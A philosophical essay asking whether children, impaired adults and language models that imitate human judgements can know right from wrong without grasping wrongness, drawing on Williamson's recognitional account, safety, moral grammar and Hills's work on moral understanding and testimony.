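# Moral knowledge without grasp of moral properties: children, impaired adults and models that imitate human moral judgements

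## What would it be to know right from wrong without grasping what wrongness is?

Moral knowledge is knowledge of what is right, wrong, fair or cruel, for example that slavery is wrong, or that it was unkind to laugh at a boy who fell over. Philosophers who write about it mostly have in mind adults who can state and defend their moral beliefs. Young children seem to know some of the same things but can defend very little, and some adults with cognitive impairments seem to be in a similar position. Language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, often answer moral questions as people would. Whether any of these children, adults or models know what they appear to know depends a good deal on what it takes to grasp wrongness.

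Suppose Mia wants the red truck Ben is playing with at nursery, so she pulls it out of his hands and walks off, and Ben cries. Nina, who is four, sees this and says that it was wrong. Her uncle wasn't there, but a friend he trusts tells him that what Mia did with the truck was wrong, and he repeats it at dinner without thinking about it. A language model is given a written description of the scene and asked whether Mia did anything wrong, and it outputs that she did. The moral verdict (the judgement that a particular act is right, wrong, permissible or required) is the same and correct in each case, but the basis for it may be very different.

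### Four levels of grasp

At a minimum, a correct verdict could rest on an ability to sort wrong acts from other acts. Park, in *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts*, describes one simple way of doing this. A person stores a prototype, a weighted summary of the features that members of a class usually have, and counts a new case as a member when it is similar enough. The prototype for dogs might include barking and playing fetch, and the one for wrong acts might include snatching, hitting and somebody in tears. Nina could judge many cases correctly this way, and so could a program, though both would have trouble with the nurse whose injection leaves a child in tears. Nina's uncle can tell wrong acts from harmless ones as well as anybody, but on this occasion his friend did it for him.

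Possessing the concept requires more, though philosophers disagree about how much, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the nature of concept possession "a bit mysterious". A common test is Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which says that someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, and that *b* is F, for other things and features she can think about. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) gives the example that anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. So if Nina has the concept of wrongness, and isn't just making a noise that goes with crying, she can use it in new thoughts. She can wonder whether it would have been wrong to take the truck if Ben had finished with it, or whether she herself did something wrong yesterday. How general this ability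 must be is disputed, and *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker constraint than Evans's strong version.

For moral concepts, Semler also requires the ability to tell moral norms, such as one against hitting, from conventional ones, such as a rule about what to wear to school. She thinks toddlers can act but have no moral concepts. Nina is a little older than a toddler, and psychologists would have to determine whether she can make the distinction. The language model raises a different problem, because the constraint is about thoughts, and a program that can put "wrong" into any grammatical sentence will pass every verbal test of it, whether or not the sentences express thoughts. Semler grants that some existing systems use even moral concepts accurately, but she does not conclude that they have them.

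A person may also know why the act was wrong. The relevant facts are that Ben was using the truck, Mia took it by force, and he was upset, not that the truck was red. Many philosophers call this knowledge moral understanding and describe it as a set of abilities, roughly to explain the verdict and to apply the explanation to similar cases. The uncle lacks it for this act, though he would gain it immediately if somebody told him what happened. Nina may have it but be unable to put it into words. The model will produce a fluent explanation on request, but that explanation may have played no part in producing the verdict.

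A person may also have a view about what kind of property wrongness is, such as whether it depends on God's will, on what a society agrees to, or on neither. Most adults never settle this, so it would be strange to require it of a four-year-old. But even young children have some beliefs about it. *Even young children can distinguish between different kinds of moral beliefs* (Dolan, 2016) reports research in which preschoolers and adults held similar beliefs about how objective widely shared moral beliefs are. *Children deny that God can change fundamental moral principles, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes work by Madeline Reinecke and Larisa Solomon with the result stated in its title. A child who gives such an answer has a commitment about wrongness, though not a theory of it. She may have that commitment and be unable to say why Mia shouldn't have taken the truck, so a higher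 level does not always require the one below it.

The phrase "moral knowledge without grasp" is therefore ambiguous. If grasp means a worked-out view of wrongness, nearly everybody who has moral knowledge lacks it, and the claim is uninteresting. If grasp means only having the concept of wrongness, the claim is nearly contradictory, since it is hard to see how someone could believe that an act was wrong without that concept. The serious dispute is about knowing why acts are wrong, and about how rich a concept of wrongness has to be.

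### What talk of moral knowledge supposes

A moral property is a feature, such as being wrong, unfair or kind, that an act, a person or an institution may have. Moral knowledge is a true moral belief that someone holds in a way good enough to count as knowing rather than being right by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* defines it in roughly the same way, as justified true moral belief, and both definitions require that there be moral truths.

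Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, takes moral realism to include at least the claim that when people talk about what is good, bad, right or wrong, they often state truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, and that they know many of these truths. Realists differ over what makes them true. Some place moral properties in the natural world that science studies, some in a realm of their own, and some in the will of God.

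Non-cognitivists think that "that was wrong" expresses an attitude or a prescription, not a belief that could be true or false. On the usual reading, there is then no moral knowledge, although some non-cognitivists allow that moral claims can be "true" in a thin sense. Relativists think that moral claims are true or false, but only relative to a culture or a point of view. This allows for moral knowledge but, as G. E. Moore pointed out, it means that two people from different cultures who seem to contradict each other are really talking about different things. Error theorists say that moral claims are meant to state truths but fail to, because nothing has the properties they ascribe. *Morality, Cognition and the Language Analogy* describes the worry behind this view, which is that a full description of the physical facts seems to leave no room for moral facts.

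If the error theorists are right, Nina, her uncle and the model have all produced the same falsehood, so any talk of knowledge here assumes that some moral claims are true. Williamson (2022) openly makes this assumption in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, which concerns the everyday moral knowledge of ordinary people rather than the theories of moral philosophers. He argues that the normal standards for knowledge should apply. A person brought up among flat-earthers would have thought the earth flat, but this doesn't show that the rest of us don't know it is round. Likewise, the fact that a person brought up in a slave-owning society would have thought slavery acceptable doesn't show that the rest of us don't know it is wrong. This answers one quick argument for scepticism, but it doesn't settle which moral beliefs, or whose, are good enough to count as knowledge.

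### Water before chemistry

People drank water and told it apart from lamp oil for thousands of years before chemists discovered, in the late eighteenth century, that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. They still knew that there was water in their wells. On one influential view, sketched in Rey's *Concepts* (1998), people have the concept of water because they interact with H2O itself and defer to experts to define it, whatever they privately believe about it. Williamson makes the related point that someone can learn the words "furze" and "gorse" at different times of year and fully understand both without realising that they name one plant. Understanding a word for something doesn't require knowing everything about what the thing is. Perhaps, then, Nina can pick out wrongness as her ancestors picked out water, by a recognitional capacity (an ability to tell that a case has a property without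 working it out from a definition).

The parallel between moral words and words like "water" and "cow" may fail in several places. People who use words like "water" and "cow" are ready to be corrected about what they apply to. Park describes an experiment by the psychologist Frank Keil about an animal that looks and sounds like a horse, wears a saddle and eats oats, but that blood tests and x-rays show to have the insides of a cow. Older children and adults judged it a cow. It is much less clear which experts could settle what is wrong. Nina's uncle defers to a friend, who perhaps defers to her parents, and the chain may never reach anyone who understands wrongness as a chemist understands water.

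Moral disagreement also tends to persist after people agree on the other facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that two people can accept that capital punishment doesn't deter and still differ over whether it is ever justified. One explanation is that there is no moral fact to find. A sceptic has to rule out the others: that the parties differ over religion or psychology, that self-interest clouds their judgement, or that the moral facts are very complicated. Whatever the explanation, people disagree least about simple cases like the toy. Nobody seriously disputes that one should pull a drowning toddler out of a pond, even if it ruins one's suit.

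David Hume pointed to a deeper difference. Knowing that a jug holds water moves nobody who isn't thirsty, but judging an act wrong seems enough to make a person somewhat reluctant to do it. If beliefs never motivate without a desire, then moral judgements are not beliefs, and so not knowledge. The argument is valid, though philosophers have attacked every premise. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a newer worry, which accepts that there are moral truths, as realists claim, but questions their use. Besides what we ought to do, there will be what we "ought-twin" to do, where ought-twin is a similar but distinct notion, and knowing all the facts about both leaves open which of them to act on. That worry is more about the use of moral knowledge than its existence, so it doesn't defeat the parallel.

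Water also has effects on us, such as wetting the hand and quenching thirst, while many philosophers suspect that wrongness, if it exists, causes nothing. Williamson answers that the main current theories of knowledge require no causal link, and that nobody has shown moral properties to be inert anyway. His answer seems enough for the parallel with water to support a modest claim, that someone can know that something has a property without knowing what the property is, provided that the property exists and the person is suitably sensitive to it. The parallel can't show that Nina is suitably sensitive to wrongness.

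### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, the underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on particular occasions. A tired speaker may garble a sentence and still know English. Writers on AI have applied the distinction to ethics, where moral performance means producing morally acceptable outputs, however they come about, and moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) both draw roughly this distinction.

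In Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, speakers know more about their language than their slips suggest. The worry about language models is the reverse, that their outputs suggest more competence than they have. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that we ordinarily explain a person's performance by their competence, but that we cannot safely infer an underlying moral capacity from a model's good answers. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test for the difference, told the UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." He complains that researchers have credited models with moral expertise because their advice sounds plausible.

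Competence in this sense is not quite the same as knowing why an act is wrong. Nina may call the act wrong because Ben was using the truck and got hurt. She is then responding to the right facts, but she may be unable to give them as her reasons or to see how together they make the act wrong. Semler draws the same distinction between responding to moral reasons and understanding them.

Opinions differ sharply on the moral abilities of current models. May does not think they have moral competence, though he allows that future systems might. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that they lack moral reasoning because they cannot derive for themselves the principles they should follow. Nina would also fail to meet this standard, and her uncle probably would too. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges the most capable models probably better at moral reasoning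 than the median human. These views differ partly over what the models can do and partly over what standard they should have to meet.

### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims are easily confused. The first is that some people have moral knowledge without grasping moral properties. The second is that the same is true of at least some models trained to imitate recorded human judgements. The third is that an imitating model's verdicts are mostly true across the range of moral questions people would ask it. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false.

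Suppose that Nina does know that Mia acted wrongly. She can't explain why, but she would not easily have been mistaken about a case like this one. Suppose also that a model has learned from the records of a society that lets children take the belongings of certain other children. The model was right about Mia only by luck, because changing the children's names would have reversed its answer. In that case, the claim about people is true, but the other two claims are not.

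Suppose careful questioning shows that everyone who knows an act is wrong has some understanding of wrongness, however badly they express it, and that everyone else is only repeating what others say. Then no actual person has moral knowledge without grasping wrongness. A model might still have such knowledge, holding true and stable verdicts about toy-snatching and torture, where the human record is nearly unanimous, with nothing inside it that amounts to grasp. The same model might do badly on euthanasia, debt and war, so imitation would be a poor guide overall. Perhaps whatever is possible for a model is also possible for a person, but the claim about people covers only actual people.

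Moral verdicts can also be reliable without being knowledge. If nobody can know that an act is wrong without knowing why, and models have no beliefs, then neither people nor machines can have moral knowledge without grasping what wrongness is. A model that imitates human verdicts could still be right ninety-nine times in a hundred, if the people it copied were nearly always right and it copied them closely. It can be sensible to rely on something that has no knowledge, as drivers do with a fuel gauge.

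The claims can still be evidence for each other. May and his co-authors argue in their *Nature* paper that demonstrating a model's competence is likely to provide the best evidence that it will keep performing well at scale. Good performance on familiar kinds of cases is a reason to trust a model on those cases, but people keep facing kinds of moral questions on which nobody has recorded a judgement.

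## Can a person recognise that an act is wrong without a definition of wrongness?

Nina has no definition of wrongness, and most adults don't either. If she knows that Mia acted wrongly, she must know it in some other way. Williamson thinks this is possible because people recognise wrong acts much as they recognise giraffes or rude remarks, and few people could define a giraffe. This view is part of his wider argument, in *Good as usual* (Williamson 2025), that norms and values are similar to other features of reality and that people can know about them in similar ways.

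### Poisoning Alex

Suppose you learn from reliable news reports that somebody poisoned Alex, and you judge, without consciously reasoning through any steps, that poisoning him was wrong. You could still support your judgement by citing the circumstances. Williamson compares it with the judgement that the poisoning was premeditated. You also apply that word on the basis of your evidence without conscious steps, and nobody thinks you have a special faculty for detecting premeditation. Some philosophers would call the moral judgement an intuition. If it is, then so is the judgement about premeditation, which can still be knowledge.

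On his view, you use a recognitional capacity in both cases. Most people have such capacities for plants, furniture, vehicles and weather, and for ways of behaving, such as being hasty, timid, rude or cruel. The judgements still rest on evidence. Someone who finds a remark rude has taken in the words, the tone and who was listening, even if she couldn't say how these made it rude.

Many philosophers think that the verdict on Alex comes from a general principle instead. On their account, the reasoning goes like this:

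- Poisoning Alex was D.
- Whatever is D is wrong.
- So poisoning Alex was wrong.

D stands for a non-moral description, such as "killing a man who was threatening nobody". People learn the first premise from the news. All the moral content is in the second premise, which people supposedly know by reflection alone.

Williamson finds this implausible as psychology, because people aren't aware of any such deduction and nobody has evidence that it happens unconsciously. People are also usually surer of the conclusion than of the principle. If D is just "poisoning a man", then poisoning Hitler in 1939 is a counterexample to the principle, and a version with a more careful description may have counterexamples that nobody has thought of. Such cases would refute the principle without casting doubt on the verdict about Alex, so confidence in the verdict can't come entirely from the principle.

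His deeper objection is that the account leads to a regress. Someone who relies on a principle needs a way of telling that it is true. The most basic way to check that whatever is D is wrong, as with any generalisation, is to suppose that some unspecified act is D and work out whether it is wrong. This is the same kind of judgement as the verdict on Alex, but about an imagined act. If every verdict depended on a principle, and every principle on a further verdict, nobody could make a first moral judgement.

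Deriving the principle from a deeper one doesn't help, since the same question arises about the deeper one. Generalising from examples doesn't help either, because the examples will include verdicts on particular acts. A looser principle, that D acts are wrong other things being equal, allows for exceptions, but a person still can't tell that it is true unless she can recognise wrongness in particular cases.

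Recognition doesn't start a regress of its own. The brain does complicated work to recognise a face, but no step in that work is itself recognising a face. Once people can recognise wrong acts, they can also formulate principles, test them against cases, and use them to correct any biases they find in their recognition. Some of their later verdicts may then be inferences, which is compatible with the argument because it only rules out the view that all verdicts are inferences.

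Somebody must once have judged cases without a rule, but it needn't have been Nina, whose judgements may all be applications of rules. Her mother may have told her that snatching is wrong, and she can apply that rule without being able to recognise wrongness, just as she can obey a rule about not drinking from the blue bottle without being able to recognise bleach. The regress argument therefore gives a reason to think that people collectively have the capacity to recognise wrongness, but leaves open whether a particular child does. Nina's treatment of exceptions would be better evidence. If she thinks it was fine for a teacher to snatch scissors from a toddler, and nobody has told her so, she is relying on more than the rule.

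### Seeing that a kicking was wrong

Nina saw what Mia did, but her uncle did not. Williamson thinks that people can sometimes see with their eyes that a kicking was deliberate, and sometimes that it was wrong. He distinguishes seeing a thing from seeing that something is so. Anyone can see an Anglo-Saxon coin, but it takes an expert to see that it is Anglo-Saxon. A strong chess player sees that black is winning, and a boxer sees that his opponent is tiring. The purely visual part of the brain may deliver only shapes and colours, and so neither wrongness nor giraffes, but people still see that an animal is a giraffe and thereby know that it is one.

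Sarah McGrath, whose work he cites, has defended moral knowledge by perception at greater length. On her relaxed account, someone can know by perception that an act is wrong even if the content of her visual experience does not include its being wrong. This makes the view easier to accept, but it is then harder to explain why the knowledge is perceptual rather than inferred from what the person saw. People are also confident in their judgements about imaginary acts. The recognitional view covers these cases, because the same capacity can work on an act that someone imagines or hears described. If that is right, the capacity for recognition explains most of the knowledge, and sight is only one way of learning what happened. Nina's uncle would have done as well as she did if his friend had told him what happened.

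A sceptic might still deny that anyone can see wrongness, because the physical events cause the onlooker's belief and the wrongness plays no part. Williamson replies that most effects have many causes, at different levels of generality. If the kick had landed an inch lower, the physical facts would have been different, but the kick would still have been wrong and the onlooker would still have thought so. The wrongness may therefore correlate better with the belief than the exact physical facts do. This gives some support to the idea that the wrongness helps cause the belief, though he grants that philosophers dispute how causation relates to this kind of correlation. A critic could also propose an equally general but non-moral cause, such as the deliberate infliction of pain.

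### Safety

Recognition gives knowledge only if it isn't a matter of luck. Williamson understands this in terms of safety, the condition that the believer would not easily have been wrong. A person's belief is safe if there is no close case, meaning one similar in the relevant respects, in which someone like her arrives at a similar belief in a similar way and the belief is false. Williamson gives no measure of similarity, and he doubts that anyone could say how much is required without relying on the notion of knowledge itself.

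The words "something like p" matter in ethics because they make safety depend on similar beliefs as well as on p itself. Torturing people for fun is presumably wrong in every possible situation, so nobody could falsely believe that it is wrong. If safety concerned only that belief, someone who settled moral questions by tossing a coin would know that torture for fun is wrong whenever the coin gave that answer. Her belief is unsafe because the same method could just as easily have led her to believe that torture for money is fine.

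Whether Nina's verdict is safe depends on how she reached it. If she calls an act wrong whenever it makes somebody cry, she was right by luck. Had Mia won a race and Ben cried about losing, Nina would have called that wrong too, and such things happen at nurseries every day. If she responds to one child taking a toy that another is using, she would also have been right about a blue truck or a different pair of children. Safety depends only on similar cases, so her verdict can be safe even if she couldn't judge tax evasion. A person can therefore know a few moral truths while judging badly about the rest.

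Many philosophers find this too lenient. Internalists about knowledge think that a believer needs something within her own perspective that supports the belief, however reliable she is. Laurence BonJour's standard example is a person with perfectly reliable clairvoyance and no evidence that she has it. He thinks the beliefs she forms through clairvoyance aren't knowledge. Williamson, following Jennifer Nagel, answers that the example conflates two different people. Readers tend to imagine someone who notices a strange idea in her head and decides on poor grounds that it must be true. Someone whose clairvoyance worked like ordinary eyesight would simply find herself aware of things, and it is less obvious that she lacks knowledge.

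He adds that internalism poses no special threat to moral beliefs. A wholehearted conviction that fits with everything else the believer thinks may be as good as a belief can get from her own perspective, and moral convictions can be like that. A stricter internalist might require reasons that the believer can put into words. Nina would do badly by this standard, but her reason for thinking that an animal at the zoo is a giraffe ("it's got a long neck") is no better than her reason for her belief about the truck ("he was playing with it"). Anyone who denies on these grounds that she knows about the truck should also deny that she knows about the giraffe.

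### Growing up in the wrong place

Most people came to believe that slavery is wrong by growing up among people who believed it, and critics of moral knowledge call this process unreliable. They may reject the comparison with the flat earth because our belief about the earth rests on scientific expertise. But a flat-earth society could also have people it treats as experts, who give abstruse explanations of why the earth can't be round. The critics will say that these are not real experts, and that their society is too unlike ours to threaten our knowledge. Williamson points out that this reply dismisses the flat-earthers by starting from our knowledge that the earth is round. A moral realist can likewise start from our knowledge that slavery is wrong and dismiss slave-owners as less morally advanced. A critic who rejects this reasoning has probably already assumed that we don't know slavery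 is wrong.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on upbringing alone, but it gives no positive reason to think that our moral beliefs are safe. Some people also lived in the very society that could have led them to the wrong belief. A woman who opposed slavery in a slave-owning town in 1840 might have had brothers who accepted it despite having almost the same upbringing. Most of us would say she knew that slavery was wrong. If she did, this must be due to how she came to believe it. Perhaps she saw how her neighbours treated the people they enslaved and recognised that it was wrong, while her brothers adopted the town's opinion. Safety depends on how a person forms a belief, so it can distinguish her from her brothers. It also implies that people who merely absorb the correct opinion from their neighbours know less securely than she did, unless the neighbours could not easily have thought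 otherwise.

Her brothers presumably felt that they could recognise right and wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more recent example of homosexuality, which the dominant view in the United States and Europe held to be morally impure until recently. The dominant view there now is that gay sex is not inherently impure. The encyclopedia also raises the evolutionary worry that our emotional responses to moral questions helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, which is no reason to expect them to be accurate now. People can feel the same when they mistakenly judge an act to be wrong as when they correctly recognise that it is.

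Williamson accepts that where people really disagree, at least one side is wrong, but he thinks this leaves room for plenty of knowledge. Suppose one society condemns a gesture wherever anyone makes it, and another approves of it everywhere. Each may be right about the gesture at home, where its members know what it means, and wrong only about the other society. He also warns against collecting striking disagreements, because one can find somebody who denies almost any belief, moral or not. People are no closer to settling disputes about evolution than disputes about abortion.

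These points don't help with the case of homosexuality, where people were wrong about their own neighbours, but they suggest trusting recognition more in some areas than in others. The same encyclopedia entry reports considerable evidence that people everywhere value benevolence, fairness and loyalty, though they apply these values differently and may not extend them to a drowning toddler from another tribe. This evidence supports Nina's verdict on the truck more than it supports anyone's views about sex or outsiders.

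### How people's use of "wrong" fixes what it means

A sceptic might grant that moral beliefs are often true but attribute this to chance, since beliefs and truths that varied independently would sometimes match over a large enough range of cases. Williamson answers that "wrong" refers to what it does partly because of the cases in which speakers are willing to use it.

A traveller who hears people apply a foreign word to murder, theft and betrayal but never to gardening should not translate it as "blue", because that would make almost everything they said with it false. Philosophers call the rule she should follow a principle of charity. In Williamson's version, the correct interpretation of a word tends to be the one on which its users express the most knowledge, although other considerations also matter. If this is right, it is no accident that people who use the word "wrong" can often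 recognise wrong acts, since a property they could hardly ever recognise would be a poor candidate for what the word means.

The property a moral word refers to needn't be deep or simple, and people who use the word needn't be able to describe it. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, Williamson argues that every meaningful predicate corresponds to some property, however complicated. *Morality, Cognition and the Language Analogy* discusses Peter Railton's proposal that moral rightness is, roughly, what would be rational from a social point of view if everyone's interests counted equally and everyone had full information. The chapter objects that ordinary speakers don't seem to mean this when they call something right. They plainly don't have it in mind, but Railton could still be correct about which property rightness is, just as water contained hydrogen before the people who drank it had any idea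 of hydrogen. Hardly anyone who recognises right acts would need to recognise his definition for it to be true.

Charity may seem to make moral knowledge too easy to get. An interpreter who wanted to credit slave-owners with as much knowledge as possible might conclude that "slavery is not wrong" was true as they used the word "wrong". The best reply is that they used the word in thousands of other cases too. They condemned kidnapping and flogging when the victims were people like themselves, and an interpretation that fits those verdicts will probably make their verdict on slavery false. How well this reply works depends on how consistent a society's other judgements are, and those judgements may not always outweigh its prejudices.

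Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts nearly all of this. He worries that knowing what we ought to do still leaves open the question of what to do, but this doesn't show that Nina lacks such knowledge.

### Rules that nobody can state

Nina says "the big red truck", and "the red big truck" would sound odd to her. She is following a rule about adjective order that she has never heard and couldn't state. John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that our sense of justice might work in a similar way. John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser later developed the idea that people have a moral grammar, a set of principles they use to judge acts but can't state.

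Mikhail relied heavily on cases about runaway trolleys. Most people think that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Most also think that he may not push a man off a footbridge into its path, although both acts kill one person and save five. Many of them can't explain why they judge the cases differently. Mikhail hypothesises that they unconsciously analyse each act into means, ends and side effects, and then apply something like the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is harder to justify than causing harm that one merely foresees.

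Dwyer was more concerned with how children learn. Adults tell them off for hitting and for bad manners without saying much about how the two differ. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Elliot Turiel's experiments showed that young children react very differently to one child hitting another and to someone wearing pyjamas to school. Dwyer concluded that some of the structure of moral knowledge must be innate, as Chomsky had argued about language. *Morality, Cognition and the Language Analogy* goes further and treats moral knowledge as a competence that people acquire and develop, like their knowledge of a language.

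If these theorists are right, unconscious principles produce our verdicts. That would count against Williamson's claim that there is no evidence of such unconscious reasoning, though psychologists dispute the evidence. Joshua Greene and his colleagues, for instance, attributed the trolley verdicts to people's stronger emotional reaction to pushing someone. But an unconscious principle wouldn't revive the regress, because the regress arises for principles that a person has to find out to be true. Nina never had to check the rule about adjectives before she followed it. A moral grammar could work the same way, as an unconscious part of recognition, like the processes by which we recognise faces. Whether its verdicts amounted to knowledge would then depend on whether they were safe.

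The analogy between morality and grammar is weakest on truth. If everyone in a village says "the red big truck", they speak a different dialect and aren't making a mistake, but if everyone in a village approves of slavery, they are wrong. Speakers can hardly be mistaken about the basic rules of their language, because their competence largely determines what the language is. A moral realist can't say the same about a society and its morals. The language-analogy chapter sets out to explain both why moral codes vary so much between cultures and why some moral truths are objective, but the comparison with dialects fits the variation much better than the objectivity. Argument also has more effect on moral judgements than on grammatical ones. People give up eating meat because of arguments, but no argument will make "the red big truck" sound right. The analogy does support the possibility that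 someone follows a principle consistently without being able to state it, though it doesn't establish whether the principle is a good one.

### From ordinary adults to Nina

Four-year-olds do not appear in any of these arguments. Williamson writes about moral knowledge "available to ordinary human agents" and does not claim that young children or cognitively impaired adults have such knowledge, let alone that they have it without understanding what wrongness is. Turiel's experiments concern how children respond to questions about hitting and pyjamas, and a further argument is needed to show that those responses amount to knowledge. The language-analogy chapter draws on studies of infants, but researchers can study how moral thinking develops in infants without supposing that infants know anything about morality.

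Still, one can build an argument for the claim about children from his work. If recognition can give knowledge without a definition, if that knowledge only has to be locally safe, and if a particular child can recognise wrongness in simple cases and would not easily make mistakes about them, then she knows that some acts are wrong. Psychologists would have to test the last condition. The argument also has a philosophical gap. In the example of Alex, the person who makes the judgement can support it by citing the circumstances, so the example shows at most that he needs no principle, not that he could know the poisoning was wrong if he had nothing to say in support of the verdict.

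Recognising a giraffe is a better comparison for Nina's case. A three-year-old who can always tell giraffes from zebras knows a giraffe when she sees one, even if she can't explain how. Anyone who thinks that recognising snatching as wrong is different has to explain what else moral knowledge requires, and many philosophers believe they can. The inference is less certain for impaired adults because it depends on which abilities are impaired. An adult with very few words may still recognise cruelty at once, while one who can recite every rule about cruelty may fail to notice it when it happens in front of him.

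## Does knowing that an act is wrong require understanding why?

Nina's uncle believes that Mia acted wrongly because a friend told him so. He doesn't know what she did with the truck or why it was wrong. Many philosophers would still say that he knows she acted wrongly, provided that his friend knows it, just as he would know the truck was red if his friend had told him that.

Alison Hills agrees that people can gain moral knowledge by believing what someone tells them. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she argued that they usually can't gain moral understanding that way alone. Her account therefore allows for moral knowledge without understanding, but she doubts that such knowledge is all a good person needs.

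In Hills's main example, Mary has thought about vegetarianism for a long time and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel to animals. Suppose Mary is right, though many people would deny it. Eleanor believes her, and so knows that eating meat is wrong. According to Hills, she also knows why, because Mary told her. But if someone asks Eleanor about eating fish, or animals kept in good conditions, she doesn't know what to say.

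### Six abilities

Hills thinks that Eleanor fails to grasp the reason Mary gave her, and she explains grasp as a set of abilities. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists six of them in general terms. Applied to eating meat, they are the abilities to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong, for instance by seeing why they bring up cramped stalls;
2. explain in one's own words why it is wrong;
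3. conclude that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong, from the information that farming is cruel;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case from similar information, such as that eating foie gras is wrong because farmers force-feed the geese;
5. give the cruelty of farming as the reason, when told only that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right reason in a similar case, when told only that buying fur, say, is wrong.

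Hills believes that each ability is necessary for understanding and suspects that together they are sufficient, as long as the verdict is true and the reason is the real one. Eleanor can repeat Mary's explanation, but she can barely apply it when the case changes. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim or ride a bike, which people learn by practice and not from a description.

Nina does better than Eleanor in some ways. If she heard what happened, she would conclude that Mia acted wrongly, and she would conclude the same about a doll. She is much worse at explaining, and if she couldn't explain at all, she would not understand on this account. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, objects that this is too strict, because people start with a little understanding and build on it. A student who sees why one version of the ontological argument for God fails, but does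 not yet see what is wrong with another, surely understands something. Hills accepts that understanding comes in degrees, but only in the sense that a person can have more or less of each of the six abilities. If "he was playing with it" counts as a poor explanation rather than no explanation, then even Hills could say that Nina understands a little.

### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks that Mary and Eleanor differ in how much they know. Mary knows that farmers separate animals from their young, restrict their movement and frighten them on the way to slaughter. Eleanor knows only that the animals suffer somehow. On this view, a person knows more when she can distinguish more ways the world might be and rule out the wrong ones. If a doctor and a layperson both hear that a friend died of small cell lung cancer,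 the doctor learns more, because she can rule out other kinds of lung cancer that the layperson has never heard of.

On Sliwa's view, understanding why an act is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. She compares this to the word "empty", which can describe a drawer when we compare it with one full of junk, but not when we compare it with a vacuum chamber. Similarly, Eleanor doesn't count as understanding when we compare her with Mary, but she might at a dinner where nobody else has thought about farming. Riaz similarly holds that someone who better understands why an act is wrong knows a fuller explanation of its wrongness, including why the facts she cites are reasons at all.

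Stephen Grimm objects that a student can accept every line of a proof on her teacher's word and still not see why the theorem is true. Giving her more beliefs doesn't seem to help. Sliwa replies that the student may know that the teacher's sentences are true without knowing what they say, so she has learned less than it appears. This is plausible for a beginner in mathematics, but less so for Eleanor, who knows what "cruel" means. Sliwa has to say that Eleanor is missing the details, and that after many conversations with Mary she could understand as well as Mary does.

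Hills's main argument for separating understanding from knowledge concerns luck. Suppose all the history books your school hands out are badly wrong except the one you happen to get. You read that Stalin killed millions and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks you understand why he was evil but don't know why, since you could so easily have been given another book. Riaz answers that luck that rules out knowledge also rules out understanding. When she tried such cases on friends and relatives, they mostly agreed with her, but the sample was very small and may have been biased in her favour. Studies by Daniel Wilkenfeld and colleagues, which Sliwa cites, provide better evidence, finding no sign that people attribute understanding more readily than knowledge in cases of luck. It also sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why she should give to charity but doesn't know why.

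Sliwa and Riaz seem to have the stronger argument, but knowing that an act is wrong still doesn't require understanding why. They hold that people who understand why an act is wrong know why it is wrong. Someone can know that an act is wrong without knowing why, just as a driver can know that all the gauges in his car are dead and have no idea why.

### Taking somebody's word for it

Moral deference is believing a moral verdict only because someone else gave it, and many people find it strange. It is normal to ask a friend whether fish feel pain and believe her answer, but odder to ask her whether eating fish is wrong, believe her "yes" without hearing any reasons, and give up fish. McGrath thinks a theory of morality should explain this oddness. She thinks it is especially puzzling for moral realists, because if there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better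 at discovering them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

A moral sceptic would say that people refuse to defer to others on moral questions because nobody has any moral knowledge to pass on. Hills rejects this explanation because a sceptic should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who refuse to defer want to make up their own minds. Others say that moral experts are hard to identify, but even if they are, that can't be the whole explanation, because people who worry about the reliability of others should worry about their own too.

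Hills's own explanation is that morality requires more than correct beliefs. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth, meaning that he does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to the fact that the money belongs to the customer. She thinks his action is right but has no moral worth. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, McGrath also holds that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

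Robert Howell thinks the problem with moral deference lies in the person's character. Someone who learns from a friend that she should help the needy may know it but feel nothing when she meets a needy person. Hills answers that a person can also "just see" that something is right without caring much about it, so the problem isn't unique to deference.

None of these philosophers has to say that deference is always a mistake, and Hills explicitly denies it. She reports wide agreement that children may defer, and that adults sometimes should if their own judgement is poor. Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it unless it is blatant. When the women he lives with tell him that a man is sexist and he can't see why, he should believe them. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), argues more generally that even if understanding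 is better than mere knowledge, it is no improvement to ignore reliable testimony and have neither.

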